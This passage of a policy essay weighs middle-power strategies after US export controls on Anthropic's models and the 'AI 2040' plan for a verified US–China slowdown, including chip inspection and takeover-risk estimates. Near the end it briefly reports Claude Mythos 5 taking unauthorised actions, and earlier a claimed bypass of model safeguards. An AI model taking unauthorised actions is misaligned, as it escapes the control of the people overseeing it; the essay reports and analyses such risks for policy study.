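Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest model so they can find and repair weaknesses in their software. The project began in April with roughly 50 partners. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, Japan, Germany and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal.

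On 9 June, the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, put both under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it. The controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

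An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, many of them, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from a Chinese company, while the order cut America's allies off from everything else the models could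 do.

Foreign politicians reacted quickly. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes European alarm at an American "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who agree on little else, among those calling for Europe to control its own AI. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model British hospitals were piloting, and President Macron of France promoted a joint effort with India (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had asked Washington to lift the restrictions (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*).

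The US government eased its restrictions in stages, starting with American users. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, around 20 according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models and their safeguards, and was still negotiating over when its foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

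OpenAI announced a general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July denied that the company had needed permission, and cited a 2 June executive order that rules out compulsory licensing of new models. Yet ten days after signing that order, the administration had demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence. A foreign hospital or ministry therefore cannot rely on a rule to predict when it might lose access again.

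### Two variables and four worlds

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on where it starts, how fast the best AI improves, and the size of the "frontier premium". This premium is how far the best systems surpass open models and other cheap substitutes.

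| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are linked, because reliance on huge amounts of compute could both make progress fast and keep the leader ahead. A simpler link is that the same lag in time produces a larger gap in capabilities when progress is faster. The best open-weight models lag by four months, which amounts to an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became twice as fast and copying still took four months, the gap would be 16 points. The premium can stay small when progress is fast only if copying speeds up as much as invention does.

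In Chokepoint World, AI advances quickly and one company or a small group stays far ahead. This could happen if extra compute keeps bringing large gains, companies learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and export controls preserve the American lead in chips. Models would become far better than Mythos at hacking and military work, so American security agencies would push to limit who may use them. The United States would gain most, along with the few countries whose products it cannot do without. Other countries would lose access to the best models but still have to compete with firms that use them. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is a position in the supply chain, or some other tie that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. A country would probably need that position already, because fast progress leaves little time to build a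 new industry.

In Transform or Die, AI progresses quickly and cheap copies of the leading models keep up, perhaps because distillation continues to work. Nobody can then cut a country off from AI for long, but its competitors and criminals can get it too. Countries gain if their firms and public offices can reorganise within a few years, and lose if law, habit or a shortage of electricity holds them back. India, for example, exports a lot of software work. AI could let its firms do much more of it with the same staff, or let their customers do it themselves. A government's best preparation would be rapid adoption, enough data centres to run open models, strong defences against hackers, and help for people whose jobs disappear.

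Tiered Access would follow if progress slowed but became so expensive that only two or three companies could afford each step. Washington would have time to write lasting rules about who may use which model, much as it sells its most advanced fighter aircraft only to chosen allies. Close allies with secure data centres would do well. Countries that kept ties with both superpowers might have to accept weaker models. The best strategy would be to negotiate access early and write it into a treaty or contract.

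In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones. This resembles the future that Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, already among the heaviest users of generative AI, would be well placed. A government that had spent billions on its own frontier model would have gained little from it and done better to spend the money on skills and adoption.

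Progress is fast, but the frontier premium varies by task. Most corporate work does not need the best model. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's share of use there at about 12 per cent and its share of spending at roughly half. Anthropic's customers were paying about seven times as much for each unit of text as everyone else, which they would be unlikely to do if cheaper models served them equally well. In hacking, the best models can have an almost total advantage, as they did in the British test that only the newest models passed.

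A country can therefore experience two of these futures at once. Its insurers might process claims with a free Chinese model while its intelligence agency needs the US government's permission to use the model it wants.

### Leverage through the supply chain

Winter-Levy and colleagues think supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, calls the same strategy specialisation. It is one of four routes to "sovereign AI", by which Chatham House means a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests.

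The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan has TSMC, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Such positions take decades to build, and a country can easily lose one by mistakenly allowing a company's sale. Chatham House counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain, and wants governments to be able to block such sales.

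These countries would find their leverage hard to use. Washington switched off Fable 5 in an evening, but a supplier's embargo would take much longer to hurt. World AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If TSMC stopped supplying American companies, they would keep the chips they already had, but after a year they would have less than a third of the compute they had expected at that growth rate. That is a heavy loss, but the supplier would have been without the best AI for the whole year. An ASML embargo would take even longer to hurt, because chip factories could keep using the machines they had.

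These countries also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and Taiwan would be reckless to threaten the country it hopes will defend it. Their leverage is more useful for making Washington hesitate than for forcing it to reverse a decision, and the United States can weaken that leverage over time by building its own factories.

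### Importing American systems

Anton Leicht, a researcher at Carnegie, prefers that allies strike a bargain with the United States before any crisis. In an interview with Tom Reed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he proposed that American companies build frontier models while allies supply components, advanced manufacturing and data centres in return for access. His *Import Imperatives* makes the broader case for buying American systems rather than trying to replace them.

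Forethought adds two ways to strengthen the buyer's position. Middle powers could buy shares in the leading AI companies once they go public, and they could use frontier AI so widely that losing them as customers would be expensive. Forethought also argues that most of the workers, factories and other things AI needs to produce value are outside the United States, so much of the gain could arise there too. Data centres abroad would also help AI companies bargain with their own government.

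The June episode is evidence against relying on an AI company's commercial interests to protect access. Anthropic had strong reasons to keep its foreign customers, but it had to obey the order. A promise of access is worth much more if the American government makes it. The United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House presents as a model of alignment from a position of strength, became the first foreign partner in the Stargate data centre project by offering capital and energy. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates had struggled even to get permission to import the chips, and that no existing deal guarantees frontier access, though he expects later ones to.

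The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to giving American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for models, because she thinks such bargains would make Europe more dependent (*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, 2026). Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives an economic reason to doubt these bargains. AI companies' customers can switch to a rival instantly, while their suppliers each have a monopoly, so most of the profit will probably go to chipmakers and to the firms that put models to work. The paper recommends that middle powers pool money and talent in a shared open model.

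Much of this dispute is about the frontier premium, the advantage of using the best models instead of open ones. If a German machine-tool maker can do nearly as well with an open model, Europe would be foolish to accept the bargain for privileged access to a better one. But if the best models can design machines that open ones can't, Europe could lose its machine-tool industry by refusing. Leicht made at least one good forecast in *Cut Off*, which predicted in May that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. The order to Anthropic came the following month.

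### Adoption first and hedging

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their economies and governments. According to the version from the Foundation for American Innovation, these countries were never going to win the race to build it, so they can concentrate on using it to improve firms and bureaucracies that already work. The paper argues that Washington should welcome this as long as the systems are American. Most of the expense is in retraining staff and reorganising offices, and job losses make the change politically difficult.

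The strategy depends on somebody continuing to sell the models. If access is cut off, a tax office that has rebuilt its work around Fable 5 loses more than one that never adopted it. The office can limit the damage by making sure its software also runs on a weaker model and by practising the switch in advance.

Chatham House uses the term "hedging" for a more thorough version of this. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with the domestic company SoftBank on telecommunications, and pays for Japanese-language models for its public services. A country that hedges still relies on suppliers but aims to be able to change them. This requires engineers who can make American, European and Chinese products work together, and contracts that do not tie the government to one company. Suppliers from all three places may become suspicious, especially if the customer is an army. Hedging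 also depends on open models remaining available and close to the frontier, which China's proposed export controls have made less certain.

### A joint frontier project

The most ambitious option is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht, who doubts this will happen, told Reed it would cost about $500 billion over four years. He compares the project to a warplane, which a government buys because it needs one, not to make a profit. An almost completely independent company would run the project, hire the best engineers and give them enormous amounts of compute. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company.

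At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about 0.17 per cent of the combined output of all countries except the United States and China. A coalition that produced a third of that output would pay about 0.5 per cent of its own, so money is not the main obstacle. Leicht expects that the United States might respond by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence, blocking sales of Nvidia chips or restricting access to American coding agents. The coalition would have to threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies, so it needs supply-chain leverage before it can begin the project.

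Reed suggested a friendlier version, in which allies tell Washington they will build open "fast follower" models that stay just behind the American ones. These would give other countries an alternative to Chinese models. But they would also take customers from American companies, and Washington could not recall the models if they proved dangerous.

Europe has a precedent in Airbus, which several countries created to compete with dominant aircraft makers. But Chatham House doubts that the European Union will become a leader in frontier AI, and sees more promise in shared data centres, joint research and collective bargaining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that countries that cannot match the superpowers alone can preserve real choice by working together. A joint model makes most sense under Tiered Access, and its hardest problem is speed. If the four-year project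 started in January 2027, it would end three years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers. If AI progressed more slowly, the project would have time to succeed, but cheap models might make it unnecessary.

| Strategy | Main cost | Likely American response | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain leverage | Decades of investment | Pressure on the supplier, and factories at home | The threat works too slowly, or the country needs American protection |
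| Importing American systems | Fees, energy, land and subsidies | Welcome, with conditions | Washington cuts access anyway |
| Adoption first | Retraining, reorganisation and lost jobs | Welcome if the systems are American | The best models become unavailable |
| Hedging | Skilled staff to run several systems | Suspicion, especially of Chinese products in defence | Open models fall too far behind |
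| Joint frontier project | About $500 billion over four years | Tariffs, less intelligence, no Nvidia chips | Partners quarrel, or finish too late |

### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues think that none of this would protect a middle power. They expect an unrestricted race between the superpowers to end in domination, war or loss of control. They use the term "Vassal's Wager" for siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For the wager to succeed, that superpower has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. It then has to respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer make it do so.

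They are right that this is a poor bet, but neutrality leaves most of the risks in place. A war between the superpowers or an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy a neutral country too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country's present independence is worth 100 and it can either side with the United States or stay neutral.

| Outcome | Chance | Left to an American ally | Left to a neutral country |
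|---|---|---|---|
| The United States wins | 45% | 60 | 40 |
| China wins | 15% | 10 | 40 |
| War or loss of control | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 28.5 | 24 |

The ally expects to lose more than 70 per cent of its independence but is still better off than the neutral country, so a government could take the wager even if it fully understood the argument against it.

Amadori and colleagues therefore want middle powers to form a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued superintelligence, members would tighten export controls, then move to broad sanctions, and in the extreme case treat the project as an armed attack that justified self-defence. The measures would start small and expand as more countries joined. The coalition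 could deter everyone else if one superpower joined, or perhaps if its core members had a strong enough deterrent of their own.

In the example, a coalition with a 6 per cent chance of success would be a better choice than alliance if success preserved all 100 units and failure left its members in the neutral position. It would need about a 19 per cent chance if failure also brought American or Chinese retaliation that halved what a neutral country could keep. Those are modest requirements if the dangers are as great as Amadori and colleagues believe.

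But most countries would add almost nothing to the coalition by joining, and they would benefit from its success whether or not they joined. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make a real difference, so Washington would offer them the best private terms to stay out. These four would also have to choose how to use their leverage. The Netherlands, for example, cannot promise ASML's machines in return for frontier models while threatening to withhold the machines unless work on better models stops.

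### Poorer countries

Most poorer countries do not have this choice, because they make little that frontier companies cannot buy elsewhere. They are also badly placed to pursue a strategy of adopting AI. Leicht and Ball's strategy depends on functioning economies and bureaucracies, which they see as separating middle powers from the least developed countries. Lack of electricity is one reason the poorest countries still use so little generative AI.

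Low wages also reduce the benefit of expensive models. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. At the prices OpenAI announced in June, a task involving reading 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would cost $1.10 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 22 cents on Luna, the cheapest version. The table shows how much working time the model has to save on the task to cover its cost.

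| Model | Worker paid $2 an hour | Worker paid $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 33 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Luna | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

An office in a poor country therefore has much less reason to buy the best model, and more reason to care whether a cheap one is good enough. Jane Munga of Carnegie similarly argues that African developers choose between American and Chinese models for practical reasons of price, access and control. She thinks Washington is neglecting the competition for these developers while it focuses on building the most advanced models.

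Low wages do not protect a country's exports in the same way. If a London bank pays a firm in Nairobi to check documents, it will compare the firm's price with the price of AI, not with wages in London. A country could lose this work before its own businesses gain much from AI. There is little direct evidence yet of how large such losses will be.

Foreign models may also serve local needs poorly. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that systems trained mainly on English texts and Western law could underrepresent Indigenous languages in Latin America and describe regional politics in foreign terms. If a model's weights are open, local engineers with the necessary data and hardware can adapt it to a language its developer ignored.

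Poorer countries have some bargaining power as customers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies as increasingly important buyers, partners and suppliers, and says the United States has a short and probably shrinking period in which to shape how AI spreads. A government courted by both superpowers could ask for power stations and training as well as cheap software. Its position would weaken greatly if the frontier premium grew, because a superpower that could sell all the AI its chips could run would need poor customers less.

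## A US–China agreement to slow down

Amadori and colleagues look to middle powers to stop the race to superintelligence, but the United States and China could also agree to slow it themselves. The most detailed plan for this is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It follows a recommended course, Plan A, year by year. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors assume that the US government chooses wisely and that other governments behave as they really would. They present the US government's choices as a recommendation and only the consequences as a forecast. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), their estimates of the chance that Plan A will happen range from 3 to 15 per cent.

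### From the 2028 election to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. A series of alarming new models, like Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, convinces officials that they are losing control of events, but analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will overtake it. In 2029 the president proposes that both countries slow down together, and China accepts. Without a deal, AI would have automated all AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed about a year later.

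| Year | What governments do | Who has the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Pass a transparency law that changes little | A few American companies, with a growing lead |
| 2029 | Declare their compute, admit inspectors and pause training | The same companies, but their lead stops growing |
| 2030–2034 | Let training resume in public, under a shared ceiling | Dozens of companies in many countries, as they catch up |
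| 2035 | Stop at the level of top human experts | Many countries, at about the same level |
| 2040 | Loosen the limits and move carefully towards superintelligence | Many countries, which start handing authority to AI |

During the pause, companies can run existing models but can't train new ones. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the agreement, which becomes known as the Consortium. When training resumes, the United States and China raise the ceiling on capabilities together, at the same rate. Companies have to publish how they train their models, though they keep the weights secret. Other companies can catch up because the leaders' methods are public and the leaders' capabilities are capped. The Consortium wants most progress to come from bigger training runs rather than new ideas, because governments can stop a training run by switching off the data centre, but they have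 no way to withdraw an idea after it is published.

The pause of 2035 gives researchers and large numbers of expert-level AI systems time to work out how to make a superintelligence do what people want. In the story, this takes five years. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours interview that even a decade might not be enough (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Plan A allows the pause to continue until the problem is solved.

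### How the deal would redistribute power

The Consortium gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 per cent and all other countries 45 per cent. Their current shares of the compute acquired since 2022 are about 72, 10 and 18 per cent. The United States would give up about half its share and China's would double, reducing the American advantage over China in compute from about seven to one to less than two to one.

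Most of the remaining 45 per cent goes to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip industries, such as France, India and South Korea. Other countries get richer but fall further behind. In 2032 the United States starts paying every American adult a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 a year from fees on compute and robots, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. By 2035 the figures are about $1 million and $9,000. Larsen and colleagues call this a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair.

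The agreement also has to stop one superpower from outgrowing the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would become nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. Plan A limits growth to one doubling a year by capping compute. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that growth anywhere near this fast is realistic. He thinks that even 50 per cent growth over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country, and the scenario has that much growth in 2032 alone.

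In the scenario, China accepts the deal because it is losing. The United States leads in both models and compute in 2029, and Beijing fears what Washington might do with superintelligence. It also worries about unemployment and about AI that nobody controls. The deal would give China a fifth of the world's compute and access to everyone's research, which is better than falling further behind each year.

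The American motive is harder to explain, because the leading country gives up the most. Kokotajlo argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, endangers its owner through the loss of control and concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe. He thinks AI systems would be more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. An American government that believed in neither danger would have little reason to accept 35 per cent.

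China may not think it is losing either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) cites China's lead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots as reason to doubt that such a confident power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. This argument works if both governments agree about who is behind, but if each expects to win, neither will want to slow down.

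Others think China would accept equality but not a deal that made American superiority official, as a 35–20 split would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, grants that there may be no terms both sides could accept, but notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them. The gap that opened between American and Chinese models in late 2026 gives Beijing more reason to negotiate and Washington less.

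### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

The two governments do not trust each other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Alexander divides the task into three steps:

1. The governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each chip to a licensed buyer.
2. They find the chips that already exist, using sales records, satellite images and inspections.
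3. They move all chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit.

Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, make the first declarations. Within a year, declarations cover every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s. At first, investigators can't trace about 1 per cent of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records. They use satellite images to find half of these chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

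Devices in the data centres then have to show that the chips are running permitted work. Alexander expects this technology to take one or two years to develop. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later devices would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, according to estimates Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox. Money is therefore a small obstacle, but the engineering is less certain. An inspector could repeat a sample of the work to check that a company had described it honestly, but a model doesn't always give identical results on different hardware. Someone could also tamper with the chips or the monitoring devices.

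Close monitoring also creates a risk of government surveillance. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to most of what people and businesses ask AI, and only a small part of the world's compute would come with a guarantee that nobody stores the questions. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that a government could easily keep the monitoring and drop the guarantee. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse in a world where fewer companies and countries had frontier AI. Even if both claims are true, a government determined to abuse its access could still do so.

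### Covert projects

Even good inspectors will miss some chips. The thresholds above imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so 1 per cent would be 2.8 million, more than all the compute China had at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's median estimate. Alexander, who assumes a party that cheats could hide 1.5 per cent, reports that it would still need more than a decade to turn that compute into a decisive strategic advantage.

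A covert project falls behind because legal compute grows so quickly. By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, and the covert project's 2.8 million are less than 0.005 per cent of the total. The open projects also have AI that can help their countries defend themselves. This is one reason Larsen and colleagues want data centre construction to continue during a slowdown.

But public research helps the covert project, which can copy every published method without revealing any of its own. If the methods improve enough, a few hidden chips might eventually be enough to train dangerous AI, and Alexander accepts that no agreement of this kind could survive once academic computers could do the same. The Consortium can delay this by discouraging research into more efficient methods, but companies would still have a commercial reason to look for them. The reliability of the decade estimate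 therefore depends on the forecast of how fast such methods improve.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

More data centres make it harder for a covert project to keep up, but they also make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Compute grows more than 200-fold, from 280 million to 60 billion H100-equivalents. If the agreement failed in 2034, both superpowers could resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped, and an intelligence explosion could be even faster than the one they had avoided.

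Larsen and colleagues propose "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent this. Each superpower would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. The United States would do the same with its chips in Mongolia. A country that broke the agreement in order to race would therefore lose the compute it needed.

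The following table applies today's shares to 2029 and the agreed shares to 2034, and assumes that the old chips still work.

| | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, before the deal | 200 million | 28 million | 7 to 1 |
| 2034, under the deal | 21 billion | 12 billion | 1.75 to 1 |
| After the deal fails and both destroy their new centres | 200 million | 28 million | 7 to 1 |

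If the deal failed, China would lose almost all its compute, and its position relative to the United States would get much worse. The United States would lose 99 per cent of its compute but regain its old advantage. The threat would therefore be a stronger deterrent to an American president who cared about prosperity than to one who cared only about staying ahead of China. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the opposite case, in which China's economy depends less on AI than America's does, and Beijing gains ground by forcing both countries to destroy their chips. The scheme removes the reward for cheating only if both countries would lose about equally, or if both care more about what they have than about how they compare with each other.

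As with threats of sabotage, there is also no clear red line that would set off the destruction, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. In one episode from the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve of it, but American regulators do not. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten each other by telephone until both agree to a ban.

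Critics object that Plan A has no procedure to settle such disputes before they reach that point. Kokotajlo answered that his group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought public research with case-by-case bargaining was better than secret racing. He is probably right while relations are good, but two governments in a crisis over Taiwan would need something more reliable than a phone call, because each could suspect that the other's complaint about AI was an excuse.

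### Sabotage, a unilateral slowdown or a shutdown

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other courses of action, and a supplement splits two of them, Plans B and C, into two versions each. The table below combines the two versions of Plan B, one of which includes physical attacks. Eli Lifland's estimates, which Hamamoto collects, assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The third column gives the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of the probability that each plan will be the one that happens.

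| Plan | Main idea | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified agreement with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China and use the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulate American companies, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
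| D | Race at almost full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and his co-authors disagree widely about some of them. Their estimates of the chance that humans would avoid a takeover under Plan D range from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt). All five think Plan D is the most likely plan. On Lifland's figures, American regulation without an agreement with China would achieve more than two fifths of the improvement from Plan D to Plan A.

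The plans also leave different countries in charge. Plan B resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but without a matching promise of restraint. It also merges the main American companies' work into a project under the president. If Plan B succeeds, the United States and its chosen partners dominate. Under Plan D, the most power goes to whoever controls the first superintelligence, if anyone does.

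Plan S is a shutdown in which the United States, China and nearly everyone else stop improving frontier AI and ban research into better methods, but people go on using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar aim. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in each training run, track chips and restrict dangerous research. If no one could build better models, countries would compete mainly on how well they used existing ones. This could help China, which has many factories, although America's larger stock of chips would let it run more copies of the models.

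Larsen and colleagues think a shutdown might be better than Plan A and would be easier for officials to administer. They recommend against it because they expect it to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research completed than under Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead worries about Plan A itself, because he expects people using AI for safety research to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks Plan A is valuable mainly because it might produce evidence frightening enough to persuade governments to shut down AI development.

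Which plan is better depends on how long a treaty can last and how much researchers can learn from more capable AI. RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, in which governments sign a treaty after an accident and then cheat, is a reason to doubt that a treaty would last under either plan.

### If the deal collapses or superintelligence does not come

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have about a one in three chance of failing before the 2035 pause and an even chance of failing before 2040. Past arms control agreements give little reassurance, since the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear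 deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Alexander uses these cases to argue against moving too slowly. A long delay also postpones cures and leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that better AI might reduce. Larsen answers critics who want faster progress by saying that Plan A moves quickly until AI reaches the level of top human experts and pauses only then. If AI at that level is as useful as he expects, people would get most of the medical and economic benefits before 2040. If only superintelligence could provide those benefits, people would lose much more from the pause.

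Progress could instead stall before superintelligence. The ceiling would then have little effect, because no model would reach it. But the United States would have given up half its share of compute and moved new data centres to Mongolia to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

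Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about this should agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep to such an agreement, since developers have already passed many supposed warning signs. A government could also take Plan A's steps in order of cost, starting with counting chips and developing inspection devices. These steps would be cheap and easy to abandon, and would still help enforce export controls. Dividing the world's compute could wait for stronger evidence.

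### Talks and training pauses in 2026

By spring 2026, Mythos had made the subject more urgent. The article *MAD problem* reported that some people in America and China were quietly considering whether the two countries could agree on guardrails. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

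Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This promise did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

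None of these commitments limits training or opens a data centre to foreign inspectors, so they fall well short of Plan A's first year. The incident channel could still help prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. Kokotajlo expects a real deal to look less like a single treaty and more like the Second World War alliance between Washington and Moscow, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. A standing dialogue could grow into that. But inspectors will need written rights to enter Chinese data centres, and neither side can verify a spoken promise about military decisions.

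Companies can slow down without an international agreement. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The company had earlier paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

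Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Yet the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

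Both can be right. A delay at one company matters a great deal to that company, but the world reaches dangerous capabilities when any developer does, and the others kept working. For the same reason, the delay barely changed America's position relative to China's. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily, but that doing so alone gives the world very little extra time. A six-week pause by every leading developer could give it up to six weeks.

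National regulation falls between these two cases, because it would bind all American companies but no Chinese ones. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend around half their compute on AI research, and that cutting this to about a tenth would slow the race considerably. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If he is right, the United States could slow down without losing much of its lead. If Chinese developers instead kept their present pace while American progress halved, a seven-month American lead would disappear in 14 months.

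## Choosing a policy without knowing which future will come

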